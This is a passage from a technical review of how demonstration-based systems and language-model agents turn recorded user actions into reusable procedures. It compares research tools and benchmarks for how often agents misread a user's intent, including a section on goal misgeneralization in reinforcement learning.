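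This leaves part of the choice until replay. The lines have no formal syntax, so the parser has to guess what each one refers to, and Lau reports that it could pick the wrong action. If a page has two buttons labelled "Search", the text alone doesn't identify which one is meant. A wrong choice in the middle of a script usually makes all the later steps go wrong. CoScripter did poorly against Ringer, but that comparison measured whether scripts could replay at all, so it provides little evidence of how often the parser misread a line.

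Copying a demonstrated step doesn't help a user who wants every row of a long table. Rousillon (Chasins, Mueller and Bodik, 2018) asks the user to collect the first row and infers the others. It finds the part of the page that contains that row's items and treats neighboring parts with the same structure as further rows. In *SemanticOn*, Pu, Fu and colleagues (2022) credit this line of work with letting people with little programming experience collect data spread across several websites.

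But items with similar structure can differ in meaning. An advertisement laid out like a search result would become a row in the table. Rousillon outputs a program in a language called Helena. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *WebRobot* that, in their experience, Helena's features don't always make it easy to correct a wrong program.

### How WebRobot guesses a loop and tests it

Dong and colleagues built WebRobot to find loops while the user works. In their main example, a user wants the address and phone number of every Subway restaurant near each zip code in a list. She enters the first zip code, presses "Go", and copies the address and phone number of each of the first two restaurants. After these six actions, WebRobot proposes a loop over all the restaurants on the page.

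The system first guesses that two similar actions, such as copying the first address and copying the second, are the same step in the first and second rounds of a loop. It then fills in the rest of the loop from the actions between them. To do this, it often has to replace the recorded location of an element, such as "the first box in the second column", with a more general data description, such as "any box of the restaurant type".

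WebRobot then tests the guess against the recording. It simulates the loop on the page structures it saved before each recorded action, because a wrong guess on the live site might press a button that deletes something. If the simulated loop reproduces recorded actions beyond its first round, WebRobot keeps the loop. Among the programs that reproduce the whole recording and also predict a further action, it tries to choose the smallest.

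Ellie approves a few predictions and WebRobot finishes the page, but it stops there because she has never shown it how to reach the next one. She clicks "next page" and copies two more restaurants. WebRobot now has a program with two separate loops, one per page. It finds an outer loop that covers all the pages only when she clicks "next page" again. When she enters the second zip code and presses "Go", it adds a third loop around the other two. WebRobot proposes four programs in turn, and each one fits everything recorded up to that point.

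To evaluate WebRobot, Dong and colleagues collected 76 web tasks from a forum for users of iMacros, a commercial recorder, and wrote a correct program for each. They gave WebRobot the first action of the correct run and had it predict the second, then gave it the first two and had it predict the third, and so on. In 68% of the tasks, it predicted at least 95% of the actions correctly, within half a second each. Its final program was the intended one in 91% of the tasks.

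The success rate was lower when the developers used the complete tool themselves, including its interface. They automated 76% of the tasks, demonstrating about ten actions for each. The interface caused 11 of the 18 failures, and the part that infers the program caused the other 7. Eight undergraduates, with an average of four years of programming experience, each automated five of the tasks, although some had to restart after a misclick.

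WebRobot found more than one program for 59 of the 76 tasks, and as many as 101 for a single task. Most of these programs predicted the same next action, and their predictions differed at any point in only 21 tasks.

WebRobot chose a wrong program for a job site that has numbered pages and a button for the next ten pages, but no "next page" button. Its language has no loop for that arrangement, so it produced a series of separate loops, which predicted 88% of the actions correctly. Testing against the recording couldn't rule this program out because it matched the recorded actions. In another task, the user wanted sports matches marked either "match" or "match highlight", and WebRobot failed because its data descriptions can't contain "or".

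### Conditions based on meaning

After using WebRobot, some participants asked for a way to filter what it collected. A photography student might want only the group portraits from a gallery of thousands, but nothing in a page's structure marks a picture as a group portrait. Pu and colleagues added this kind of filter in SemanticOn, which runs on top of WebRobot.

The user can write the condition as a sentence, or mark the relevant part of a sample picture or text and have SemanticOn suggest conditions. The user then demonstrates the actions as before. When the program runs, image and language models compare each new item with the condition and keep the items that are similar enough. The user can refine the condition during the run or add and remove items by hand.

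Ten participants completed a series of tasks with both methods. They extracted 80.8% of the required data and took a little over six minutes per task. Marking an example took less effort than writing a condition, but it gave participants less control and fewer ways to clarify what they meant when the suggestions were wrong. The 80.8% figure doesn't separate items the models misjudged from items the participants described badly.

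DiLogics, a 2023 successor from some of the same researchers, uses similarity of meaning to choose which steps to run. The user demonstrates the steps for one kind of request, and the system reuses them for new requests with similar meanings. This lets one program handle different requests differently, but two requests can have similar meanings and still need different steps.

### Tracing a wrong choice to its cause

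These systems choose procedures from a language that a designer fixed in advance, and most rank those procedures in an order that a designer wrote. This limits the mistakes they can make. SMARTedit can move the cursor to the wrong word, but it can't email the document, because its language has no such action. If a system has only three descriptions of the clerk's email, it can misread that choice in only two ways.

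It also lets a developer diagnose a wrong choice by checking whether the intended procedure is still in the version space. If it is, the preferences ranked it too low, as happened with "ample", and the developer can change a weight. If it isn't, either the language never contained it, as with Zorn's "pictures" pages, or a demonstration ruled it out, as with the clerk's slip. More demonstrations would have corrected "ample", but they could not have made Gulwani's tool find a word it had no way to search for.

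Changing a preference can break tasks that used to work. For example, copying less would help with "Mr. Roger" but hurt with "M.Sipser". Singh and Gulwani therefore learned their weights from data. This makes a wrong choice somewhat harder to explain, although people still chose the clues and the language.

In SemanticOn, the actions still form a program that a developer can inspect, but a similarity score decides which items they apply to. Even if a condition such as "friends posing together" is exactly what the user meant, the score might admit a photograph of strangers at a bus stop, and the developer could not find the reason by reading the program.

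## How do language-model agents turn a demonstration into a reusable procedure?

SemanticOn used language models only to decide which items met a condition. In the 2026 recording features, a language model writes the whole procedure, and a language model reads it each time the user wants the task done.

### From recording to replay

To use OpenAI's feature, the user selects "Record a skill" and can add context to a suggested opening prompt. Codex then observes their actions and the contents of their windows until they stop the recording. According to OpenAI, it then drafts a skill that describes when to use it, what inputs it needs, what steps to follow, and how to check that the task succeeded. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill similarly but adds rules of thumb and known ways the task can fail.

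To write these parts, the model has to settle questions that the clerk's recording left open. The first part determines when the procedure applies, the list of inputs determines which values are parameters, and the steps contain the data descriptions.

Codex treats the skill as context for a new task and can use any available tool, including mouse clicks, browser actions and plugins. It may never repeat a recorded click, so the term "replay" is slightly misleading. If the clerk has installed an email plugin, the agent could search for the latest email instead of opening the top row of the inbox. That search might also cover archived messages, so "the latest email" could refer to a different message.

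Anthropic's Record a Skill also captures speech if the user leaves the microphone on. It stops recording after about ten minutes and sends Claude everything up to that point, as if the user had pressed "Done". A clerk who ran out of time before pressing "Send" would therefore submit a demonstration without its last step.

Claude proposes a skill based on the recording for the user to approve. According to Anthropic, if the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead. A second demonstration works differently than in SMARTedit, where every surviving candidate still reproduced the earlier examples. Claude rewrites a page of text, and nobody can check the new version against the full original recording because Anthropic keeps screenshots but not the video or audio. If the clerk's second recording shows Ben's restaurant receipt, the update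 might correct the category but drop a detail that only the first recording supported.

Claude first reads only a skill's name and description, and uses the description to decide whether to open the rest. Anthropic limits the description to 200 characters. The description "File an expense from an emailed receipt" fits, but it could lead Claude to open the skill when the clerk wants to claim a personal taxi fare that follows different rules.

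OpenAI first offered its recorder only in Codex, but it now also works in ChatGPT Work, another part of the ChatGPT desktop app, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 6 and 12 November 2026 list meeting and billing features but no change to Record a Skill.

Neither company's documentation explains how the model chooses among the procedures that fit a recording. Two research systems, Alloy and Work2Skill, are easier to examine because the instructions given to their models are published.

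### Alloy's graph of subtasks

Alloy, a browser extension from October 2025, draws a workflow diagram beside the web page while the user works. Each box is a subtask, such as searching for flights, and arrows connect it to the subtasks that need its results.

The recorder logs clicks, typed and selected text, submitted forms and visited pages. It ignores clicks on backgrounds and other elements that carry little information. Three language-model agents then process the log:

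1. The first extracts the user's goal, the constraints, and up to three things the user seems to care about.
2. The second turns the events into a list of readable actions and groups them into phases.
3. The third combines these into a graph with as few boxes as possible. For each box it writes a prompt with a purpose, inputs, outputs, conditions to check first, steps, and something to try if a step fails.

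The first two agents have instructions to keep every concrete value exactly as recorded, which postpones the choice between parameters and constants. But the second agent must already choose a data description, because it has to describe each click. One sample action in its instructions is "select cheapest flight", although the flight a user clicks might also be the earliest or the only direct one.

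When the workflow runs, each box becomes a separate agent that operates the browser. Before or after a run, the user can delete boxes, redraw arrows, record a subtask again or reword its prompt. Alloy has no loops or conditions, so the user would have to write an instruction like "file one claim for each unread email" into a box's prompt.

To reuse a workflow, the user types what is different this time, such as New York instead of Chicago. One model replaces the task-specific values with labelled placeholders. A second model fills them in using the request and "reasonable inference", but it is also instructed to leave out the detailed steps and keep a general description of the task. Adapting a workflow can therefore remove some of what the user demonstrated. For example, if a clerk enters the amount before the category because the site clears the category whenever the amount changes, the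 adapted workflow could lose that order the first time the clerk reuses it.

*ALLOY* reports a study with 12 people aged 20 to 24, all but one of whom had used web agents before. The tasks were writing social media posts about a trip, planning a weekend away, and collecting news about changes to US visa policy. Each person did one task with Alloy, one by building a workflow by hand in Alloy's editor, and one by prompting a single agent, and judged for themselves whether the results were satisfactory.

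| Satisfactory on the first attempt | Alloy | Workflow built by hand | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Trip planning | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Visa news | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| **Total** | **9 of 12** | **10 of 12** | **7 of 12** |

The researchers conclude that Alloy captured people's intent better than prompting or hand-built workflows. The results don't support this for hand-built workflows, which did slightly better than Alloy, and Alloy's whole lead over prompting comes from the easiest task. With four people in each group, one different outcome would change a success rate by 25 percentage points. Alloy did better in participants' ratings, averaging 6.13 out of 7 for overall experience on the two harder tasks, compared with 4.00 for prompting.

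All 12 participants adapted their Alloy workflow to a similar task within two attempts. The new tasks kept the structure of the old ones, with New York replacing Chicago, so two readings of a demonstration would rarely have produced different results. Participants could also be happy with an itinerary even if the agent put it together in a way they never demonstrated.

Users found some misreadings. Alloy put two independent subtasks in sequence, and the user rearranged them to run in parallel. In another case, an agent used the wrong departure information, and the user discovered this only in the finished result. The graph was on screen throughout, but only two of the 12 participants noticed it changing during the demonstration.

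### How Work2Skill writes and tests skills

Work2Skill (October 2026) uses a single agent to turn a recording into a skill. The agent reads a written description of the task and then chooses which parts of the recording to inspect. If it can't tell what a click did, it can look at the button in a screenshot and then at a later video frame to see what changed. It can also return to the recording after writing a draft. For one restaurant booking, GPT-5.5 made 30 tool calls and examined 22 screenshots before finishing the skill.

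The instructions tell the agent to replace names, dates and other recorded values with parameters "when they are inputs rather than reusable constants". It should keep formulas, selection rules and any required order, and leave out misclicks unless they show how to recover from a problem. If the evidence is incomplete, it should write an on-screen check or state the limitation. The model still has to decide whether a value such as "Travel" is an input or a reusable constant.

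Liao prints in full the skill from a restaurant booking. The user wanted a table for ten at Cotogna. The agent also had to find three other restaurants in the Scranton area as a fallback and save the top two as favorites. The skill turns the restaurant, the date, the party size and the note to the restaurant into parameters. In the skill, "top two" means the first two restaurants in a list sorted by rating, unless the task names another order.

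The skill is less clear about whether the area can change. Its list of inputs gives "three other Scranton-area restaurants" as an example of something that can vary, but its steps limit the choice to "Scranton-area results". If someone asked for fallbacks in Philadelphia, one agent might replace Scranton with Philadelphia, while another might follow the steps and search in Scranton.

To test the method, the researchers recorded 350 successful demonstrations, averaging about a minute and a half each. Of these, 64 came from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal and office tasks, and 286 from OSWorld-Verified, which covers general desktop and web tasks. Four models each attempted the tasks without a skill and then with one it had written itself. The models also attempted modified versions of the 64 MyPCBench tasks, using the skills written for the original tasks.

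| Average score out of 100, without and with a skill | MyPCBench | Changed MyPCBench tasks | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 → 85.3 | 73.5 → 81.8 | 74.5 → 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 → 86.2 | 83.3 → 87.2 | 79.2 → 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 → 44.6 | 42.9 → 51.6 | 32.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 → 34.1 | 27.8 → 36.3 | 27.5 → 33.4 |

The scores include partial credit. Even with a skill made from the same task it was attempting, GPT-5.5 fully completed only 48% of MyPCBench tasks, up from 23%.

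The demonstrations seem to have helped partly because the model generalized from them. When the researchers gave the models a plain list of the demonstrated actions, produced by an earlier system called ShowUI-Aloha, GPT-5.5's score on MyPCBench rose by less than 3 points and Opus 4.8's fell by about 2. The quality of the recording also mattered. When the researchers withheld the indexed screenshots, the labels of the clicked elements, or the keystroke logs with their screen annotations, GPT-5.5's score with the resulting skills fell by 5 to 11 points.

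The changed tasks are the better test of generalization, because a skill that only stored the original values could do well on the original tasks. In one pair, the demonstration showed how to book a Friday evening flight to New York with a seat on the left, and the changed task was to book a Tuesday morning flight to Philadelphia with a seat on the right. Every model scored higher with the skills, by 3.9 to 8.6 points.

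Even this test is weak evidence of whether a skill captures what the user meant, because neither the model that wrote the skill nor the agent that followed it had to infer the user's intent from clicks. The model had a written description of the task as well as the recording, and the agent had complete written instructions for the new task, which took priority over the skill. The clerk might type only "file this month's claim", without mentioning Ana or travel.

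Work2Skill also never runs a draft before saving it, whereas WebRobot tested each loop against the recording. Work2Skill's final check covers the file's format and whether the agent used its tools as required. A saved skill could therefore fail to reproduce its own demonstration, in which case it would not even be a candidate procedure.

This looser connection to the recording helps when the user makes a mistake. A single wrong click could leave SMARTedit with no candidate programs, but a language model can treat the clerk's opening of the second message as an accident and leave out that step. It can also wrongly treat a deliberate exception as an accident.

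### Where the preference comes from

FlashFill had a hand-written rule that made it copy text instead of inserting a constant. A language model has no such rule, so if it favors "the email from Ana" over "the latest email", the preference comes mostly from what it learned in training about how people handle email, receipts and expense claims.

A language model can draw on much more than SMARTedit's assumption that people search for texts of about five characters. Plenty of writing about office work suggests that a receipt's place in the inbox rarely matters, while the person who spent the money usually does. The model can use this information even if nobody anticipated expense claims.

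However, the model learns mostly what is typical. *ALLOY* notes that users' personal ways of working are usually hidden from an agent trained on average behavior. Suppose the clerk's company really does file client dinners under "Travel", and the clerk demonstrates this correctly. The recording would eliminate "Meals" from a version space, but a language model might still write "choose the category that matches the receipt", because most companies work that way. The next dinner would then go under "Meals".

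Developers can influence the choice through their instructions, but the effects are hard to predict. Liao replaced Work2Skill's short instructions with longer ones that listed the stages of the work in order, and kept the model, the recordings and the rules for writing skills the same. The average score fell by 4 points. The researchers suggest that fixing the order of the stages may have narrowed what the model looked at, but they could measure the effect only by running the tasks. Unlike SMARTedit, a language model has no single weight to correct, so the developer has to reword the instructions, run the tasks again and check whether other skills got worse.

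### Two skills from one recording

A model could plausibly write either of these skills from the clerk's original recording:

| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| When to use | The user asks to file an expense. | The user asks to file Ana Ruiz's travel expenses. |
| Inputs | The expense category. | None. |
| Steps | 1. Open the latest email and download the attached PDF. 2. Enter the amount on the expense site. 3. Choose the category the user gave. 4. Send the claim to Lee. | 1. Open the latest email from Ana Ruiz and download the receipt. 2. Enter the amount on the expense site. 3. Choose "Travel". 4. Send the claim to Ana's manager. |
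| Checks | The amount matches the PDF, and the site confirms the claim. | The amount matches the receipt, and the site confirms the claim. |

Both skills reproduce the recording if the clerk supplies "Travel" as the category for Skill A. On the day of the caterer's invoice, an agent following Skill A literally would file the invoice, while one following Skill B would find Ana's receipt. When Ben sends his restaurant receipt, Skill A works if the clerk supplies "Meals", but Skill B would lead the agent back to Ana's last email, whose receipt the clerk has already claimed.

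The checks wouldn't catch either mistake. The amount matches the caterer's PDF because the agent copied it from there, and the expense site accepts the claim. The model wrote the steps and the checks from the same interpretation of the recording, so a mistake in that interpretation can affect both.

Saving one skill also discards the other interpretations that fit the demonstration. SMARTedit kept its second-ranked interpretation of the comment-deletion task and could switch to it after a correction. Skill A contains no record that "the email from Ana" also fit, unless the model mentions this in the skill's text.

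Using the skill then requires a second interpretation. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) divides the use of a skill into discovery, interpretation, execution and completion. The agent selects a skill during discovery and works out what its instructions mean for the current task during interpretation. In Liao's tests, the agent interpreted the instructions without access to the recording.

The two interpretations can be written as one formula. Let D be the demonstration, x a new case and s a possible skill text. W(s | D) is the probability that the first model writes s, and R(a | s, x) is the probability that the second model responds to s by doing a. Then:

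P(a | D, x) = Σ W(s | D) × R(a | s, x), over every text s

In SMARTedit, a given procedure always produced the same result on a given document, so R was either 0 or 1. An agent following English instructions can produce different results on the same document, so R can fall between 0 and 1. The skill's text is fixed once the clerk saves it, but R still matters at every replay.

Suppose the clerk did mean Ana's travel expenses, so Skill B describes the task accurately. Ana's first receipt showed only one figure, so "enter the amount" was clear. The next month, she sends a hotel bill with a total of $480 and a balance of $380 after a deposit. The clerk would claim $480, but the agent enters $380. The agent has followed the skill's wording but misread the clerk's intent, even though it has the right person and category. If the skill had said "enter the total", this would be an execution error.

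A second interpretation can also make up for a flaw in a skill. An agent following Skill A might open the caterer's invoice, realize that it isn't an employee's expense, and look for another message. A conventional macro couldn't do that. But the clerk would then rely on the agent to depart from its instructions in the right cases.

The model that reads a skill may not be the one that wrote it. A vendor can replace its model between two replays. Users can also export skills to other tools that support the same format, according to OpenAI's *Introducing skills in ChatGPT*, and Vaughan lists Claude Code and Gemini CLI among those tools. Another model could interpret "the amount" differently even if nobody edits the skill.

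Liao tested skills written by GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5 itself and on the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 85.3 and 36.7 respectively on MyPCBench. Most of that gap existed without any skill, and the skills raised the two scores by similar amounts, 10.5 and 12.4 points. Skills written by Qwen3.5-9B raised GPT-5.5's score by only 1.1 points. The quality of the writing therefore matters, but the scores don't distinguish a misread instruction from a badly aimed click, so they can't show how often an agent misinterprets a written skill.

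## How often do language-model agents infer the wrong intent from demonstrations?

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for the clerk's situation, in which an agent gets one silent recording and has to handle a new case next month. Many researchers have measured whether a demonstration helps an agent finish a task, which is easier to measure. A few have given models or people ambiguous evidence and noted which interpretation they chose.

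### When the demonstration shows the task itself

Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, studied how software should format a recorded demonstration for a language model. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 85 Google Slides tasks, seeing a demonstration of each task in one of four formats or none at all. The model wrote commands for Google Slides, and software ran them and checked the resulting presentation. The team ran each task three times in each condition and counted it as passed if at least two runs succeeded.

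For 43 of the tasks, the written description was vague, such as "make this slide look more professional".

| What the model received besides the description | Vague tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 of 43 (76.7%) |
| A flat list of actions | 37 of 43 (86.0%) |
| A flat list with a type label on each action | 37 of 43 (86.0%) |
| Actions grouped under named subgoals | 39 of 43 (90.7%) |
| Grouped actions with conditions and marked parameters | 39 of 43 (90.7%) |

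The other 42 tasks had precise descriptions, and the model passed between 85.7% and 88.1% of them in every condition.

Most of the improvement on the vague tasks came from know-how in the demonstrations. Six of these tasks failed without a demonstration and passed with one, whether its steps were grouped or in a flat list. For example, the demonstration of adding a question-and-answer slide included a keyboard shortcut that the model didn't produce on its own.

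Two tasks account for the gap between flat and grouped steps, and the model had passed both without any demonstration. One was to make a title and subtitle consistent. The flat list didn't separate the steps for the title from those for the subtitle, and the model confused them and failed all three runs. With grouped steps, it succeeded in two of three.

These pass rates don't measure intent misgeneralization. The demonstration showed the same task the model then had to do, so copying the recorded values would usually work. The checker also accepted any reasonable change. In the consistency task, it checked only that the title and subtitle had the same size and weight. If a user had demonstrated the company's standard 36-point bold and the model had made everything 12-point, the model would still have passed. The experiment also doesn't show whether marking parameters is useful, because the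 values rarely had to change.

In two of the precise tasks, which are closer to the clerk's problem, the demonstrations contained coordinates or colors that didn't fit the task. The model passed both tasks in every run without a demonstration and failed them in every run with one, whatever its format. Demonstrations helped on a few other precise tasks, so the average hardly changed. Two tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the results suggest that a recorded value can override a clear written instruction.

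### Tests of newer models

Researchers have since given demonstrations to models newer than Claude Sonnet 4. *UI-Mate* (2026), by a team at Tencent, reports that on 33 long office tasks, its agent fully completed the task in 35.4% of runs with a demonstration and 17.2% without one. Each demonstration again showed the same task, this time performed by a stronger agent. On 30 general computer tasks, demonstrations raised the agent's score on 18 and lowered it on 4. The team suggests that a demonstration can do harm when the agent misapplies it or when it conflicts with what is on the screen.

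The Tencent team also prepared 45 tasks to test generalization, each with a recording of a person doing a related but different task. The team has tried only ten of them so far. The demonstrations helped on balance after the researchers repeated the demonstrated segment to match the number of items in the new task. The agent then no longer had to infer how many times to run a loop, which is one of its hardest inferences. Even then, the results were too unstable for the team to present as a main finding.

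Other tests also supply much of what the clerk's agent would have to infer:

- In *Instruction Agent* (2025), a person demonstrated each of 20 tasks that three other agents had failed, and the agent then attempted the same task.
- *OS-Marathon* (2026) uses one demonstration of a few subtasks to guide long, repetitive jobs such as expense forms, on the premise that the remaining subtasks follow similar logic.
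- In *LegacyWorld* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a procedure from one screen recording, but it also receives the task's parameters and an example of the expected response.

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) tests more directly whether a learned procedure works on a new case. Its system, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, refined a procedure on generated variants of a task. The researchers then ran the procedure unchanged on the original task. The procedures succeeded in all three runs on 55.0% of tasks when the variants differed from the original in their values, and on 60.0% when they differed in their starting state. Procedures that read the changing values from the user's request transferred much more often than those that kept values from training.

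The success rate for a single run was only a little higher than the rate for three successful runs in a row. Most procedures therefore gave the same result each time on the new case, and rerunning one that failed would seldom help. However, the user's request contained the new values, so these failures show how often a system treats a parameter as a constant even when the right value is available in writing. That mistake is easier to avoid than misreading a silent recording.

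Older studies also provide limited evidence because their agents received written requests. In *AdaptAgent*, Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024) gave web agents one or two demonstrations of other tasks from the same website or field. This raised success rates by 3.36 to 7.21 percentage points, although the best agent still completed fewer than 25% of tasks. The request stated what the user wanted, so the demonstration mainly taught the agent how such sites work. In a smaller test on 30 tasks, increasing the number of demonstrations from one to ten improved results only slightly.

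On one of its two benchmarks, *AdaptAgent* counted a task as successful only if the agent's whole sequence of steps matched a person's, so an agent that got the right result by another route would fail. A failure on this benchmark therefore might not reflect a misread intent. Xing and colleagues' checker, by contrast, was too lenient to reveal one.

### Examples that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used deliberately ambiguous examples in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3 sixteen labelled reviews. Every review labelled 1 praised a movie, and every review labelled 0 criticized a restaurant, so the label could depend on the opinion or the subject. They then tested the model on reviews where the two rules gave different answers, such as praise for a restaurant.

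GPT-3 tended strongly to sort reviews by opinion. For other kinds of text, its tendency depended on the version of the model. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the original version tended to rely on superficial cues such as shared words, while a version further trained to follow instructions relied on the meaning. The same may hold for recordings.

Si and colleagues also tried to make the models follow the less natural rule by replacing half the examples with ones that fit only that rule. On average, the instruction-trained version followed it in 51.6% of test cases, up from 30.5%. In almost half the cases, it still gave the answer that matched a rule its examples contradicted. SMARTedit would have discarded that rule at the first contradiction. Attaching an explanation to each example worked better than the extra evidence, raising the figure to 64.3%.

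In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models a similar problem. Each sentence had two features that could determine its label. For instance, "The researcher is in the museum" mentions both a person and an indoor place. They labelled up to twenty sentences and saw the correct label after each one. The best model, again a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, identified the intended rule more reliably than people did. Every model did worse than an ideal learner, which makes no mistakes once the examples have ruled out all but one rule.

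With two examples and instructions that withheld the rule, most models and human participants could only guess. But when the intended rule was whether the sentence contained a "not", the participants did better than the models and answered every question correctly. They apparently shared a sense that a negation matters more than the other feature, a proper name. The models lacked this preference. An agent that also lacks it could misread a demonstration that any colleague would understand.

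All these experiments tested models from 2022 or earlier on sorting sentences, so their percentages don't apply to current computer-use agents. They do show that a model's preference is measurable and can persist despite contrary examples.

### Guessing the goal from recorded clicks

The closest evidence about recordings comes from *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro recorded screens and clicks and asked them to write the user's goal, which reverses the usual test of turning a written goal into clicks. The recordings came from collections in which people had carried out written tasks, so the researchers knew the true goal.

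They judged whether the recording achieved the goal the model had written, and whether that goal matched the real one. Two goals match if any reasonable way of achieving either would also achieve the other. "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" doesn't match "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh", because a later train would satisfy only the broader request.

| | Goal fits the recording | Goal matches the real one |
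|---|---|---|
| Websites, GPT-4 | 86% | 44% |
| Websites, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 58% |
| Websites, people | all | 80% |
| Android, GPT-4 | 78% | 59% |
| Android, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% | 57% |
| Android, people | all | 76% |

The difference between the columns is the share of goals that fit the recording but weren't what the user wanted. On websites, this share was 42% for GPT-4, 29% for Gemini and 20% for people.

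Many of those mismatches would cause errors on a later run. In one recording, the goal was to watch the trailer for the top-rated movie, but a model could write "Watch The Dark Knight trailer". Both goals lead to the same clicks until another movie becomes the top-rated. The clerk has the same problem with "the latest email" and "the email from Ana". Other mismatches may be harmless, since a description can be a little too broad without changing what an agent does next.

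The human results show that people can read the screen correctly and still infer the wrong intent. In one recording, a user picked the only truck in the list with 12-inch wheels, which was also the cheapest. Two people independently described the goal as booking the cheapest truck. In another kind of case, the user wanted to turn on the Wi-Fi but it was already on, so the recording showed only a visit to the settings page. People guessed that the user wanted to see the settings. Similarly, if the expense form already showed "Travel", the recording wouldn't show the clerk choosing it.

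Interpreters can agree on a user's goal and still be wrong. The two people's descriptions matched each other for 94% of the Android recordings, but on average they matched the real goal for only 76%. Several models interpreting the clerk's recording could likewise all give the same wrong answer.

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) continued this work with a model small enough to run on a phone. The model summarizes each step, then combines the summaries into a goal. In early trials, it filled its summaries with guesses about why the user had acted, and these guesses interfered with the second stage. The researchers gave the model a separate field for the guesses and deleted that field before the summaries were combined.

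Cohen and colleagues broke each goal into separate facts, such as the destination and date of a flight. On web recordings, about 81% of the facts in the model's answers were correct, and the answers included about 75% of the facts in the real goals. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower on the two measures combined. The researchers examined 20 examples closely and found misread screens, missing details and invented facts. Better models should make fewer of these errors, but they would still have to guess the reasons for a user's choices.

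Cohen and colleagues suggest treating the 80% and 76% that people achieved as a practical upper limit for the task. If that is roughly right, a model that reads every screen perfectly would still get the goal wrong for about one recording in five. The figure for office work could be higher or lower. Each web recording stays on a single site, and Berkovitch and colleagues think most are unambiguous.

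### A test that would give an error rate

Si and colleagues' method would also work for recorded procedures. A researcher would list the procedures that fit a demonstration, build new cases where those procedures give different results, and record which one the agent follows.

The clerk's first recording left 54 candidates, each a different combination of readings of four choices. Four new cases can separate these readings, each changing one choice and keeping everything else as recorded.

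| Choice | New case | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The top message is from Omar and already read. Below it are an unread message from Ben and an older, read one from Ana. | Omar's receipt: "latest". Ben's: "latest unread". Ana's: "latest from Ana". |
| Attachment | Ana's email has a photo followed by a PDF. | The photo: "first". The PDF: "PDF". No file: "only". |
| Category | The receipt is from a restaurant, and the last claim was for office supplies. | "Travel": always the same. "Meals": derived from the merchant. "Office supplies": same as the last claim. |
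| Approver | Ana now reports to Kim. | Lee: always Lee. Kim: the employee's manager. |

A fifth case should be one where all 54 candidates lead to the same action, such as another travel receipt from Ana at the top of the inbox. Failures there would be execution errors, and their frequency would help the researcher interpret the other results. An agent might also do something that doesn't fit any listed candidate, like searching for the word "receipt". The researcher would then add a candidate that fits this behavior and check whether the cases still distinguish it from the others.

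The agent should receive only the recording and a short request like "file this month's claim", since a fuller request could give away the answer. A language model may write a different skill each time, so the researcher needs several skills from the same recording. Running twenty skills five times on each of the five cases would take 500 runs. The researcher could also read each skill before running it. If the skill contains "the email from Ana" but the agent opens Omar's message, the mistake happened during replay, not when the model wrote the skill.

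These runs would show the agent's preferences, but whether a preference is wrong depends on what users mean. Let F(h) be the share of runs in which the agent follows reading h, and U(h) the share of users who mean h when they make this recording. The agent can't tell those users apart, so on cases where the readings differ:

error rate = 1 − Σ U(h) × F(h), over every reading h

Suppose the agent follows "latest" in 60% of runs, "latest unread" in 10% and "latest from Ana" in 30%. Suppose also that, of the users who make this recording, 20% mean "latest", 10% mean "latest unread" and 70% mean "latest from Ana". The agent then does what the user meant 0.12 + 0.01 + 0.21 = 34% of the time, so it is wrong 66% of the time. An agent that always chose the latest email from Ana would be wrong 30% of the time, and no agent could do better with the recording alone.

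To estimate U, researchers would have to ask people what they meant, preferably before the agent's output influences their answers. They would also need to know how often the readings differ in practice. If they differ on only one month's inbox in ten, an error rate of 66% on those inboxes means that 6.6% of all claims are wrong. A test using only those inboxes would overstate the everyday risk, while a test on ordinary inboxes might need hundreds of runs to detect the problem.

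Running the test again after a second demonstration would show whether the agent uses new evidence. The second demonstration, which uses Ben's restaurant receipt, rules out "latest from Ana" and "always Travel" as interpretations. An agent that still looks for Ana's email would be making the same mistake as GPT-3 when it kept a rule that half its examples contradicted.

### Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning

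Researchers have already run tests of this kind in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past the coin to the end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it was pursuing the wrong goal.

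Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had earned the same reward throughout training, just as "the latest email" and "the email from Ana" picked out the same message in the recording. In both situations, the agent can competently complete the wrong task. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the reward is correct. They also found it in a language model that had seen only ten examples, all arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When a later problem had no unknowns, the model still asked an unnecessary question before answering.

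The remedies differ, though. The CoinRun agent learned from very many attempts, and its designers could move the coin during training so that the reward would correct the agent. The clerk provides only one or two demonstrations, and no automatic score shows that the caterer's invoice was the wrong one to file. But the clerk knows why the email was the right one and can explain it in a sentence.

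## What do narration, further examples and corrections add?

If the clerk says "I'm opening the latest one from Ana because she sends the receipts", the 54 candidates from the first recording drop to 18. Recording another claim just like the first would rule out none of them.

### Teaching PLOW by talking

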